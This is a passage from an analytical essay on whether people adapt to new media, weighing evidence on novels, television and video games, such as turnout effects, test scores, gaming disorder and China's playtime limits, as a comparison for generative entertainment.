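The alarm faded without anyone collecting better evidence. In Britain, this happened as the novel's reputation rose. According to *This Pestiferous Reading*, disapproval was strongest in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and began to ease only with Sir Walter Scott's huge sales and critical success. The German complaints lasted longer. Batts found a writer in 1850 who objected to superficial reading and coffee drinking, and another in 1894 who blamed horror novels for a murderer's crimes in Hamburg. But by then Protestant schoolmasters were recommending "good" literature, so the quarrel had moved from how much people read to what they read. Open Forum's *The disreputable birth of the novel* notes that people now praise novels for the escapism that once made them seem dangerous.

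The best-supported explanation for why people stopped objecting to novels is that novels became respectable, but this explains little because the two claims are nearly the same. It also doesn't explain why Scott succeeded where earlier novelists had not.

Schooling may have helped. Around 1800 German scholars published a lot of advice on how to read, hoping that better readers would demand better books. The philosopher Fichte recommended reading a work once for an overview and then again in detail, questioning the author as an experimenter questions nature. Josette Frank later expected similar learning to make comics and radio safe. But Josephson's study examines how scholars imagined readers and does not establish whether anybody took the advice. Mass education also made reading ordinary, so it was no longer a privilege to defend.

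Orben's explanation, that attention moves to a newer technology, fits this case less well than it fits radio, because Scott's success came some eighty years before the cinema. At most, critics moved on to newer kinds of print, such as the horror novels of the 1890s. Bausinger considers whether warnings tend to peak while a novelty is spreading fastest and die down once people are used to it. He is not satisfied with this either, because it doesn't explain why people get used to things.

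On the five senses of adaptation, novel reading comes out as follows.

| Sense | Novel reading |
|---|---|
| Alarm fades | Yes, though in Germany it took most of a century |
| Use levels off or falls | No. Reading spread to city workers and country people in the late nineteenth century; hours per reader unknown |
| No lasting harm appears | No sign of mass harm; small or rare harm untested |
| People learn control | Unknown. Scholars offered advice, but nobody recorded its effect |
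| Institutions adjust | Partly. Schools adopted approved literature, but nothing shows that this or the bans reduced harm |

Governments restricted much more than *Werther*. Austria closed every lending library from 1799 to 1811, according to The World of the Habsburgs' *I want more! The revolution in reading in the eighteenth century*, and German states curbed the reading societies around 1800. These governments acted at least partly out of fear of revolution, so even if a ban was effective, we could infer little about whether it protected readers from harm from their own reading.

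The row on harm has the weakest evidence, even though novels are the favorite example of people who make the adaptation argument. Nobody in the eighteenth century measured how novel readers slept, worked or felt, or compared them with similar people who didn't read novels. Literate people were richer than the rest, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have been misleading. As with radio, we can reject the prediction of mass ruin, but we can't say how many people neglected their work or families for novels.

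The novel also differed from generative entertainment in ways that probably made it easier to live with. A novel came to an end, and the reader then had to find and pay for another. Like a radio serial, it was the same for everyone, and it could not change according to what had kept a particular reader up the night before. Publishers did learn what readers liked. In 1780 Möser invented a publisher who wrote that sentimentality was worth more to him than a silver mine, because it had won over 20,000 women readers in Germany. But even this publisher could respond to them only by bringing out another book, which would again be the same for every reader.

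## Television

Television allows a better test of adaptation than novels or radio drama, because researchers studied it while it was still spreading, and economists later found ways to separate its effects from other changes at the time. Commercial broadcasting began in the United States in 1941, and 87% of American households had a set by 1960 (Gentzkow 2006, *Television and Voter Turnout*). Some people expected television to improve public life, and one observer in 1951 called it "a better medium for truth". Others feared it, for at least four reasons.

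### Four fears

The first fear was that television would make viewers addicted and passive. In *The Plug-In Drug* (1977), the journalist Marie Winn argued that watching television harmed children, whatever the program, because it put them into something like a trance. Neil Postman worried more about the public than the individual viewer. He thought that television turned news, politics and religion into entertainment, and that people who learned about the world this way would lose the ability to follow a serious argument.

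The second fear was that television encouraged violence. A US task force on the media concluded that television violence was "one major contributory factor" in the violence of American society. Orben thinks the task force lacked good evidence for this. She also quotes a 1989 editorial in the journal *Pediatrics*, which warned doctors not to play down television's effects merely because the literature lacked "straightforward, statistically validated research".

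Critics also thought television damaged learning, and blamed it for the fall in average verbal scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, during the 1970s. The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) tested a version of this claim in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that television had contributed to the decline in participation in American clubs and associations by keeping people at home.

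These fears should be assessed separately, because a child could watch television for hours without becoming violent, and a town could lose its clubs while its children still did well at school.

### What children gave up in order to watch

The first large study came from Britain. For *Television and the Child* (1958), Hilde Himmelweit, A. N. Oppenheim and Pamela Vince matched children in four English cities who had television at home with similar children who did not. They also tested children in Norwich before and after some of their families bought sets. They found that television did not make children more aggressive and did not dominate their lives.

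American researchers measured what viewing replaced. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe a survey of 622 Boston children in 1950 and 1951, in which Eleanor Maccoby matched children with and without television by age, sex and social class. The children with television listened to less radio, saw fewer films and read less. But they spent about an hour and a half more a day on media overall, so most of their viewing time must have come from other activities. They stayed up nearly 30 minutes later, did less homework and got less active play.

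In 1959 Wilbur Schramm, Jack Lyle and Edwin Parker compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First-graders in the town with television watched for an average of 100 minutes a day. They spent 35 fewer minutes on radio than first-graders in the other town, 33 fewer on play, 20 fewer on reading and films, and 13 fewer sleeping. These losses total 101 minutes, which accounts for all of the viewing. About a third of the viewing replaced radio, which adults had worried about a few years earlier. Sixth-graders showed similar changes and also did 15 fewer minutes of homework.

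Differences other than television could explain the results of both comparisons, because families that bought a set early may have differed from their neighbors in ways that matching missed, and two towns can differ for many reasons. Tannis MacBeth Williams had the chance to make a better comparison in the 1970s, when she learned of a Canadian town that had no television because of poor reception but was about to get it. In *The Impact of Television* (1986), Williams and her colleagues compared this town, which they called Notel, with two similar towns that already had television, then went back two years later. Children in Notel had become more aggressive in the playground, while aggression in the other towns had not clearly changed. Notel's children had also lost their lead on tests of reading and creative thinking, and people there took less part in community activities.

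The before-and-after design makes these findings harder to dismiss than Maccoby's. But only one town in the study, Notel, received television for the first time, so anything else that happened there in those two years could have affected the results.

Williams and Himmelweit also disagree about aggression. One possible reason is that violent programs became more widely available after the 1950s. Another is that the researchers measured aggression differently. The evidence here does not support the task force's confidence about violence, but it doesn't show that the fear was baseless either.

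### How a staggered rollout allows a causal estimate

Williams had a natural experiment in one town, and economists later found similar ones in hundreds of places. Television reached some American cities more than ten years after others, partly for reasons unrelated to the cities themselves. The government banned new stations during the Second World War. Then, in September 1948, the Federal Communications Commission stopped issuing licenses because neighboring stations were interfering with each other. It expected to solve the problem quickly but took until April 1952. A city whose station was licensed just before the freeze could get television several years before a similar city that just missed the deadline.

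The method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares changes. Suppose town A gets television in 1948 and town B in 1954. Between 1946 and 1952, election turnout falls from 60% to 54% in A and from 50% to 48% in B. Comparing the towns' turnout in 1952 alone would be misleading, because they were different to begin with. But B's two-point fall is an estimate of how far A's turnout would have fallen without television. The remaining four points of A's fall are television's estimated effect.

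The estimate is right only if turnout in the two towns would have changed by the same amount without television. This is a problem because the places that got television first had, on average, five times the population of those that got it last and were 24% richer per person. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore adjust for population and income, and then find no clear relationship between the date of television's arrival and a place's education, age or racial makeup.

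Another version of the method uses mountains that block the television signal. Two villages may be equally far from a transmitter, but one gets a poor picture because a ridge is in the way. If the villages are otherwise alike, researchers can attribute later differences between them to television.

Both versions estimate the effect of one place having more television than another, or getting it sooner. They cannot detect a change that affected the whole country at once. For instance, if television changed how presidential candidates spoke, voters in towns without it would have heard the new kind of speech too. The method also requires a medium to reach different places at different times, so it cannot be used to study an app released everywhere on the same day.

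### Test scores in America and Italy

Gentzkow and Shapiro used a 1965 survey that included test scores for more than 300,000 American students in grades 6, 9 and 12. In areas that got television in 1954, the twelfth-graders had spent their preschool years without it, while the sixth-graders had always had it. In areas that got it in the 1940s, the grades differed much less in exposure. If early television was harmful, sixth-graders should have scored worse relative to twelfth-graders in the areas that got television later.

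In one study, an extra year of preschool television raised average test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to nothing, and the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. That is strong evidence against the worst fears. But a loss within that limit, accumulated evenly over five preschool years, could still reach 0.15 standard deviations, which would matter to a school system. The study did not cover older children's viewing or short-term effects on behavior.

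Television raised verbal, reading and general knowledge scores most among children whose families mainly spoke a language other than English, whose mothers had not finished high school, or who were not white. For children of highly educated parents, the effect was smaller and may have been negative. Gentzkow and Shapiro explain this difference by what television replaced. A child who heard little English at home could learn words from *Howdy Doody*, but a child whose parents would otherwise have been reading aloud gave up more by watching.

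The evidence from Italy is more worrying. The state broadcaster, RAI, mainly showed news, educational programs and political discussion. In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi built a commercial network, later called Mediaset, which offered soap operas, action series, cartoons and quiz shows, and had no news until 1991. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared places that received the network early with places that received it later, and found that people who had it as children were less cognitively sophisticated as adults.

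About half of Italians could get a good Mediaset signal in 1985, and 98% could by the end of 1990. Durante and colleagues compared signal strength in 1985 with the results of tests that Italian adults took in 2012. Among people who were under ten in 1985, a signal one standard deviation stronger went with scores that were lower by about a quarter of a standard deviation in numeracy and a fifth of a standard deviation in literacy. People who were older in 1985 showed no such effect. Military records of men born between 1973 and 1978 gave similar results, as did a separate study of entertainment television and conscripts in Norway.

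The estimated loss in numeracy is about 15 points, but this is imprecise, since the usual margin of error runs from about 1 point to about 30. For literacy, the margin includes zero. The researchers also had to assume that people still lived where they had grown up, although errors in that assumption would usually make an effect look smaller than it was.

The American and Italian results are compatible. The American study measured the effect of getting television at all, in homes where it sometimes replaced very little. The Italian study measured the effect of a few extra years of pure entertainment in a country that already had television, where the new channels competed with RAI's educational programs as well as with books. Television's effect on learning therefore depended on what was on and on what the child would otherwise have been doing, so Winn was probably wrong to treat the content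 of programs as irrelevant.

### Voting and village life

The evidence on civic life is more consistent. Gentzkow estimates that after television arrived in a county, it reduced turnout in congressional elections held in non-presidential years by about 2% per decade. That would explain half of the fall in turnout in those elections since the 1950s. His estimate for presidential years is smaller, about a quarter of the decline, and is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

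Gentzkow thinks people voted less because they knew less. Television covered national politics but offered little on local races, and people who bought a set cut back on newspapers and radio. In a survey of 1,899 Americans around the 1952 election, those in counties with television were less likely to be able to name the candidates, especially for Congress. He also reasoned that a station serving many congressional districts would have less time for each race. As he predicted, television reduced off-year turnout more where stations served many districts, and the number of districts made no difference in presidential years. But the number of districts had no clear effect on voters' survey answers, so this part of the explanation is less secure.

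Radio seems to have had the opposite effect. Gentzkow cites research by David Strömberg showing that the spread of radio in the 1930s raised turnout in elections for governor. Radio carried more politics than television, and people could listen to it while they read the paper. Since two broadcast media a generation apart appear to have changed turnout in opposite directions, it is hard to treat past media as a single class when forecasting the effects of the next one.

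*Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) applies the mountain method to more than 600 villages in Java, Indonesia. Social capital means the groups, contacts and trust that connect people. For each additional channel a village could receive, people spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio combined, and the village had about 7% fewer social groups, or about 12 fewer in a typical village with 179 groups. Adults also took part in about 4% fewer kinds of activity and said they trusted others less. Olken found a similar fall in participation across rural Indonesia when he compared villages before and after private channels arrived in the 1990s.

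He then looked for effects on village government. All the Javanese villages were building roads with public money, and villagers were supposed to supervise the work at open meetings. In villages with good television reception, fewer people came to these meetings. But just as many people spoke, and no more money went missing, according to engineers who estimated what each road should have cost. These villages had lost some of their social life, but they were no worse governed, at least in this respect.

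Whether that loss counts as harm depends partly on values. Some villagers may have preferred a soap opera to a savings club, as the neighbor in the earlier example preferred television to cards. Others may have wanted to keep their club but lost it because too few people came. Olken's figures cannot distinguish between these cases.

The effects in Italy persisted for years after everyone there could watch Mediaset. Places that received the network early gave Berlusconi's party about one percentage point more of the vote in 1994, and the difference lasted through five elections, until 2008. The difference was much larger among people who had been under 10 or at least 55 in 1985, the ages at which Italians watched most. In 2013 it disappeared, but the same places gave more support than others to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party led by a former comedian. A vote for either party is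 not in itself a sign of damage, but Italians who had the network early as children were also less interested in politics and less likely to belong to any association.

These studies found that entertainment took time away from newspapers, clubs and perhaps books, and that people knew or did less as a result. Some of this fits Postman's concerns, but none of the studies tested his main claim, about how television changes public argument.

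### Seventy-five years of viewing

No single series covers viewing from the 1950s to the present. The older American figures count the hours a household watches, which rise when family members watch separately. Nielsen's *Average TV Viewing for 2008-09 TV Season at All-Time High* attributes part of that season's record to additional sets in the home, along with more channels and greater use of recorders. The newer figures count hours per person and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) for the United States and *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026), the annual review by the broadcasting regulator Ofcom, for Britain.

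| Period | What the figure counts | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | US households with television | More than 4½ |
| 1960 | US households with television | About 5½ |
| 2008–09 | US households | 8 hours 21 minutes |
| 2025 | Americans aged 15 and over, television as the main activity | 2.6 |
| 2025 | People in Britain aged 4 and over, all video at home | About 4½ |

The initial excitement about television wore off. In one American town that researchers surveyed every year, the average viewer watched 13.9 hours from Monday to Friday in 1953, 15.6 in 1955 and 13.6 in 1957. Viewing had levelled off at about two and three-quarter hours a weekday within a few years of television's arrival. But viewers did not go back to what they had done before, and household viewing reached its record half a century later.

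Television still takes up half of Americans' leisure time. They spend about a tenth as much time reading as watching television, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). Some of the long growth in viewing may have filled new free time, since working-age Americans gained at least five hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003.

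Traditional television viewing has collapsed among the young. In 2025, Britons aged 16 to 24 watched only 22 minutes a day of broadcast channels, live or recorded. They watched 3 hours and 8 minutes of video a day at home in total, nearly half of it on video-sharing platforms such as YouTube. That total, which excludes anything they watched on their phones away from home, fell by 11 minutes in a year. Ofcom attributes the fall to competition from social media, games and other online entertainment. In the United States, time spent on games and leisure computing rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day between 2015 and 2025, while time spent socializing fell from 41 to 35 minutes.

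These figures show no large, lasting fall in viewing before another screen was available to replace television. They also give little sign that people tire of television after a lifetime of it. Britons aged 75 and over, many of whom have had television since childhood, watched six and a half hours of video a day in 2025, 33 minutes more than people that age watched in 2022. But retirement gives them more time to watch, and some may have few alternatives.

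### Whether viewers wanted to watch this much

Watching a lot of television is not a problem in itself if people are glad they do it. To find out whether they were, Robert Kubey and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave people pagers that beeped at random times of day and asked them to write down what they were doing and how they felt. *Television and the Quality of Life* (1990) reported that people felt relaxed and passive while watching, and that the relaxation tended to end when they switched off but the passivity lingered. In a later article, the two researchers cited Gallup polls from the 1990s in which two in five American adults and seven in ten teenagers said that they watched too much.

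In *Does Watching TV Make Us Happy?* (2007), the economists Bruno Frey, Christine Benesch and Alois Stutzer argued that people with imperfect self-control tend to watch more television than is good for them, because the reward is immediate and the harm, such as lost sleep, comes later. Using a large European survey, they found that heavy viewers were less satisfied with their lives, particularly those who had other valuable uses for their time.

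Unhappiness may also lead people to watch more television, which would produce the same pattern. People without jobs have more time to watch and are often unhappy for other reasons. In Italy in 1983, they watched 3.3 hours a day, compared with 2.4 for people with jobs. The finding about people with valuable time suggests that the idle and the retired are not driving the result, so this explanation is less likely to account for all of it. But a manager may also watch more television because of a failing marriage. Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi's findings have a similar problem, since people often turn on the television because they are already tired.

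The poll answers may also reflect snobbery. Educated people have looked down on television for decades, so someone who tells Gallup that he watches too much may only be repeating what he thinks he ought to say. But I doubt snobbery explains why seven in ten teenagers said they watched too much. If viewers had learned to control their use, it is odd that so many still said this some forty years after television became common.

 

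### Television on the five senses

| Sense | Television |
|---|---|
| Alarm fades | Largely, but only after about fifty years, and as worry moved to the internet |
| Use levels off or falls | Individual viewing leveled off early in one town, but use stayed high for decades. It fell among the young only as other screens took over |
| No lasting harm appears | Mixed. Preschool viewing in 1950s America did no detectable damage to test scores, but voting and group membership fell, and Italian children with early access to Mediaset did worse as adults. Evidence on violence conflicts |
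| People learn control | Doubtful. Many viewers went on saying that they watched too much |
| Institutions adjust | Partly, and sometimes in the medium's favor |

Alarm about television lasted into the 2000s, longer than people tend to remember. In 2001 the American Academy of Pediatrics was still advising parents to limit children to an hour or two of good programs a day, and a 2004 survey found that the vast majority of pediatricians believed television harmed brain development in children under five. Attitudes are very different today. Ofcom reports that about seven in ten of the older children and parents it surveyed think Britain's public service broadcasters offer programs that help children learn. Nobody seems to have asked the public the same question throughout, so it is unclear when attitudes changed. But the change can't have come from a finding that television was harmless, because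 the studies of turnout, village life and Italian children all appeared after 2004.

The pediatricians' advice was one way institutions adjusted to television, although Gentzkow and Shapiro doubt that a uniform limit makes sense when some children gain from watching. Italy instead loosened its restrictions. Its law allowed private stations to broadcast only locally, and Berlusconi got around this by having many local stations show the same programs at the same time. In October 1984, legal authorities in Turin and Rome demanded that his transmitters be disconnected. Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, Berlusconi's political sponsor, issued an emergency decree that let the network continue, and parliament later made it law. Berlusconi himself became prime minister in 1994.

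## Video games

Unlike television programs, which were the same for every viewer, video games respond to what the player does. That makes them the closest of the older media to generative entertainment. People have mainly feared that violent games would make children violent and that players would be unable to stop.

Doctors began with the second fear. Companies started selling video games in the early 1970s. About ten years later, when some American towns were trying to keep children out of arcades, Ross, Finestone and Lavin published the first reports of people whose gaming had damaged their lives, according to Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025) in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*. For decades afterward, much of the research was about aggression. Scholars and policymakers have since turned to mental health, as Egami, Rahman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal effect of video gaming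 on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022*. Worry about games thus moved from one harm to another without the new medium that Orben's cycle would lead us to expect.

### What became of the claim about violence

In 2005 California banned selling or renting video games to minors if the games let players kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" and lacked serious value. The industry sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, recounted the earlier scares over dime novels, films, radio dramas, comic books, television and music lyrics.

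Scalia's list resembles the adaptation argument, but he used it for a narrower purpose. A long American tradition of keeping violent stories from children would have helped California's case. The list showed that people had complained about these stories without establishing that tradition. Scalia did not offer it as proof that games were safe. He allowed that they might be a problem, and that perhaps none of the justices would let their own children play them.

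The majority also found the state's evidence weak. It came mainly from the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few others, most of it was correlational, and the effects were small. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified that the effects were about as large as those of television violence, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons or a picture of a gun produced the same effects. Because the law restricted speech, California had to prove its case, and ambiguous evidence counted against the state. The majority therefore found only that California had failed to show harm, which is weaker than finding that there was none.

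Later research has mostly gone against the violence claim without settling it. According to Egami and colleagues, early studies, mainly from the 2000s, linked violent games to aggression, but many later ones disputed the link, including some that were preregistered. In a preregistered study, researchers commit to a method before seeing the results. This matters because they can measure aggression in many ways, from word puzzles to playground fights, and if they choose a measure afterwards, they can often find one that gives the expected answer. In a 2019 registered report, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no association between adolescents' violent gaming and their aggressive behavior. Violent games could still have a small effect, or a larger one on a few children who were already aggressive, but there is little evidence that they make ordinary children dangerous.

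### Gaming disorder

The fear that players cannot stop has gained more acceptance, at least among health authorities. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study. In May 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) went further and recognized gaming disorder in the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases, the ICD-11.

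WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines gaming disorder as a pattern in which people have impaired control over their gaming, give it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continue or play even more despite the harm it does. The pattern must significantly impair their family life, education, work or another important part of life, and must normally have been evident for at least 12 months. Playing for long hours is not enough for a diagnosis.

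Twenty-six scholars had asked WHO to drop the proposal (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017, *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder*). They accepted that some gamers have serious problems but doubted that these amount to a new disorder. Few studies had looked at patients, and researchers had borrowed their criteria from drug use and gambling. Thinking about games a lot, playing to improve one's mood and lying to parents about the hours may be worrying signs in a gambler, but many happy teenage enthusiasts do the same things. Patients often had other disorders too, so heavy gaming might be their way of coping, and doctors who treated the gaming could miss the cause.

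The letter also warned that, amid a moral panic, doctors would apply the diagnosis to healthy children. Some countries had already sent children to military-style "gaming-addiction camps", and reports of abuse had followed.

*Balancing between prejudice and fact for gaming disorder* (2017) replied that refusing to recognize the disorder resembled the old view of alcoholism as a personality flaw, and that this attitude itself stigmatizes sufferers and puts their health at risk. The WHO says that clinics in many parts of the world were already treating people with the same condition. According to Musetti and colleagues, most psychiatrists and clinical psychologists supported the diagnosis, while its opponents were mainly media psychologists. The two groups may have had different people in mind, since clinicians see players in trouble and media psychologists mostly survey players who are not.

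The WHO's final definition meets some of the objections by leaving out withdrawal, tolerance, deception and escapism, which the American version includes, and by putting more weight on impairment. It is still unclear whether problem gaming is a separate illness or a way of coping with other problems. Musetti and colleagues describe a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore in which it looked more like a consequence of attention deficit and mood disorders than a separate illness. But brain studies have found similarities between people with gaming disorder and people addicted to gambling or drugs. If the coping account is right, games cause fewer extra cases of illness than there are diagnoses.

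Estimates of how common the disorder is vary widely. *Global Prevalence of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Poon, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine meta-analyses and found a median of 6.2%, with the middle half of the estimates between 4.25% and 8.3%. In meta-analyses that separated gamers from the general population, the median was 8.2% for gamers and 3.1% for the general population. The median was about 10% for males and 4% for females.

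These figures include people who merely passed a threshold on a questionnaire, and a small error rate can inflate them greatly. If 1% of a population has the disorder, and a questionnaire identifies all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, the measured rate will be about 3%, and two-thirds of the cases will be false. Aarseth and colleagues add that some respondents give extreme answers as a joke.

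Some estimates are lower. *Problematic Gaming during COVID-19 Pandemic*, a meta-analysis of 38 studies, puts the rate in the general population at about 2%. *Prevalence and Correlates of (Internet) Gaming Disorder among Young Adults in Singapore* cites a study of 560 people in China and Britain that applied WHO's criteria and found 1.8%. Probably 2% to 3% of the general population screen positive and fewer have the disorder. But Poon and colleagues put the number of players worldwide at 2.87 billion, and even 1% would be nearly 29 million.

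People's gaming problems don't last indefinitely, either. In one study that Musetti and colleagues discuss, 60.4% of those with a diagnosis had a different result a year later, although the overall rate hardly changed. Many people apparently recovered while others developed problems. However, the sample included many mild cases, and some of the changes may only reflect an unreliable diagnosis.

### Whether playing makes people feel worse

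Most older studies of gaming and mood relied on players' own estimates of how long they played, which are often inaccurate. For *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (2022), Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues persuaded seven companies to share their records. They matched the logged play of 38,935 adults with surveys that the players answered three times, about two weeks apart. They then tested whether each player felt better or worse than usual after two weeks of playing more than usual, so the fact that some unhappy people always play a lot can't distort the result.

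An extra hour a day raised players' mood by an estimated 0.03 points on a 13-point scale and lowered their life satisfaction by 0.04 points on an 11-point scale. Neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The researchers estimated that the average player would have to play ten more hours a day to notice a change in mood. Players' reasons for playing mattered more than their hours. Those who played because they enjoyed it tended to feel better afterwards, and those who felt compelled to play tended to feel worse, though the estimate for compelled play was uncertain.

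The study is weakest on the people critics worry about most. It included no children, and only 0.1% to 3% of the players the companies invited took part, depending on the game. Players who dropped out had been less satisfied with their lives than those who stayed. About 85% of the sample played either the racing game *Gran Turismo Sport* or the gentle village game *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*. The design could not detect harm that builds up over years.

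Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021), in *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, found a small positive link between play and well-being among players of two games. Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, followed 703 American adults across 150 Nintendo games. Hours played did not predict well-being over any period from an hour to a year, although the study was too imprecise to rule out an effect. Whether players thought their gaming time was well spent did predict well-being.

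A study by Egami and colleagues was closer to an experiment. When the Nintendo Switch and the PlayStation 5 were scarce during the pandemic, Japanese shops held lotteries for the right to buy one, so chance determined which of the people who wanted a console got one. Surveys of 97,602 people aged 10 to 69 between December 2020 and March 2022 included 8,192 responses from lottery entrants, which the researchers used to compare winners with losers.

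Winning a Switch lottery reduced psychological distress by about 0.2 standard deviations. Winning a PlayStation lottery reduced distress by about 0.1 standard deviations and raised life satisfaction by about 0.2. Winners also played about half an hour more a day.

These figures understate the effect of owning a console, because some winners didn't buy one and some losers got one elsewhere. To correct for this, the researchers in effect divided the difference in well-being between winners and losers by the difference in ownership. For example, if winning raised the share of owners by 30 percentage points, an average benefit of 0.18 across all winners would imply a benefit of 0.6 for the people who owned a console only because they won. The researchers estimated a large benefit of 0.6 for the Switch. For the PlayStation, they estimated benefits of 0.12 on distress and 0.23 on life satisfaction.

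The benefits may be smaller in normal times. People were unusually distressed during the pandemic. They also had little else to do, so gaming replaced less exercise and company than it otherwise might have. People who lost the console lottery may also have been disappointed, which would make the winners look better by comparison. The benefits shrank once people played for more than three hours a day. Adolescents gained less than adults from the PlayStation, but more than adults from the Switch.

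The two main studies also measured different effects. The company records show the effect of playing a little more of a game someone already has, while the lotteries show the effect of getting a console someone wants. The first hour of a new pastime could plausibly do more good than an extra hour of an old one. Neither study supports the claim that gaming makes the average adult miserable, and neither followed people who were already losing control of their gaming.

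### Whether games take time from work

People who play video games may work less even if they feel fine. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2021), Aguiar, Bils and colleagues investigated why American men aged 21 to 30 had cut their working hours since 2004 by more than older men or women had. Over the same period, these young men had shifted their leisure toward gaming and recreational computing.

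People with more free time will play more, so the economists first used time diaries to estimate how each activity grows as total leisure grows. They call an activity a "leisure luxury" if it takes up a disproportionate share of any extra free time, as gaming and recreational computing clearly did for young men. But gaming had grown by more than the extra leisure could explain. The economists inferred that games had improved, and calculated how much the improvement should have reduced young men's willingness to work. In a 2017 version of the paper, Aguiar and colleagues put the reduction at 1.5% to 3% of working hours, or 38% to 79% of the gap in hours that had opened up between younger and older men. For someone on a 40-hour week, that is roughly 35 to 70 minutes a week.

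The main difficulty is that the estimate treats any unexplained shift toward gaming as a sign of better games. Nobody observed young men quitting work because games had improved, and they may have played more because their friends had moved online or because going out had become more expensive. Scarce jobs are another possible explanation. The method accounts for the extra free time of men without work, but unemployment may also change how they want to spend it, for instance by making cheap entertainment at home more attractive.

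If the estimate is right, games took up some of young men's time, but that doesn't show they harmed the men's mental health. Someone who gives up an hour of dull work for an hour of a good game may be better off, at least until the lost experience begins to affect his pay. The estimate is also evidence against the idea that people adapt to a medium once and for all. On this account, young men spent more time on games because the games kept getting better.

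### Ratings, curfews and time limits

Under threat of federal regulation, the American industry began rating games by age. The ratings had little effect at first. In his separate opinion in *Brown*, Justice Samuel Alito cited a 2004 government test in which 69% of unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 bought games rated for players of 17 and over. By 2009, according to figures before the U.S. Supreme Court, about 20% of under-17s could buy them. Shops had evidently become stricter, but parents could still buy the games for their children, and nobody showed that the children were better off.

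Governments in Asia tried to limit playing time directly. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea's "Cinderella law", now repealed, barred online game companies from serving children under 16 between midnight and early morning. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of players' self-reports suggesting that Korea's restrictions had not reduced playing time.

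China has gone much further. From November 2019, online game companies had to limit under-18s to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays only.

To see whether the 2019 limits worked, Zendle and colleagues analyzed seven billion hours of play on about 2.4 billion Chinese gaming profiles, covering 11 weeks before the change and 11 weeks after it. The data came from Unity, a company whose software many developers use to build games. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. The share of profiles with heavy play in a given week was 0.77% before the limits and 0.88% afterwards. It also rose after the 2021 change, from 0.44% to 0.59%. Many other countries had similar or larger increases around the time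 of the 2019 change, so there is no reason to think the limits backfired.

Zendle and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the policy didn't work. Children could borrow an adult's account, and the thousands of small companies that use Unity may not have checked anyone's age. But the data do not record players' ages, which badly weakens the test. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If they made up the same share of heavy players in Unity's data, stopping all of them from playing heavily would have lowered the rate only from 0.77% to 0.72%, less than it often changed from one week to the next. The study shows that heavy play did not fall among players as a whole, but not whether it fell among children, the only people the law covered.

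### A medium that responds, with content written in advance

California had argued that games needed special treatment because the player takes part in the violence. Scalia answered that readers had been choosing what happened next since at least 1969, when *The Adventures of You: Sugarcane Island* let them decide which page to turn to. He considered the difference between such books and games one of degree. Alito was not convinced, because players could make many choices and could even use photographs to create characters who looked like real people. He thought judges should not assume that a new technology is "fundamentally the same as some older thing".

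Later research supports Scalia on one point. Games respond constantly to the player, and the average adult player seems to suffer no harm that researchers can detect over a few weeks or months. So responsiveness alone does not overwhelm most people, which is the best evidence from games for the adaptation argument.

A game's designers write its story, characters and rules in advance, even if the software adjusts the difficulty. A player can combine these in ways the designers did not expect, but cannot get a new answer from a character about something the designers never thought of. Most stories and levels eventually run out. Zendle and colleagues found that regular players became less likely to play heavily as the weeks passed, both around the 2019 limits and in 2017, when no new limits came in. They suggest that people play a particular game less heavily the longer they have had it. Online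 games that pit people against each other last longer because the other players keep doing new things, but those players have their own aims and eventually log off.

| Sense | Video games |
|---|---|
| Alarm fades | Partly. Worry about violence gave way to worry about addiction and mental health |
| Use levels off or falls | Not overall. Americans' time on games and leisure computing rose between 2015 and 2025, though players seem to tire of particular games |
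| No lasting harm appears | No sign of harm to the average adult over weeks or months. Effects on children over several years remain uncertain, and a minority have serious problems |
| People learn control | Most players do not develop a disorder. Some who do seem to recover within a year, but new cases replace them |
| Institutions adjust | Partly. American shops sold fewer adult-rated games to children; nobody has shown that the Korean or Chinese time limits reduced children's play |

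## Internet addiction and the social media feed

Unlike most games, the internet does not run out of new material, because its users keep adding to it. People have worried that others would be unable to log off for almost as long as web browsers have existed, though the first list of symptoms of internet addiction was written as a joke.

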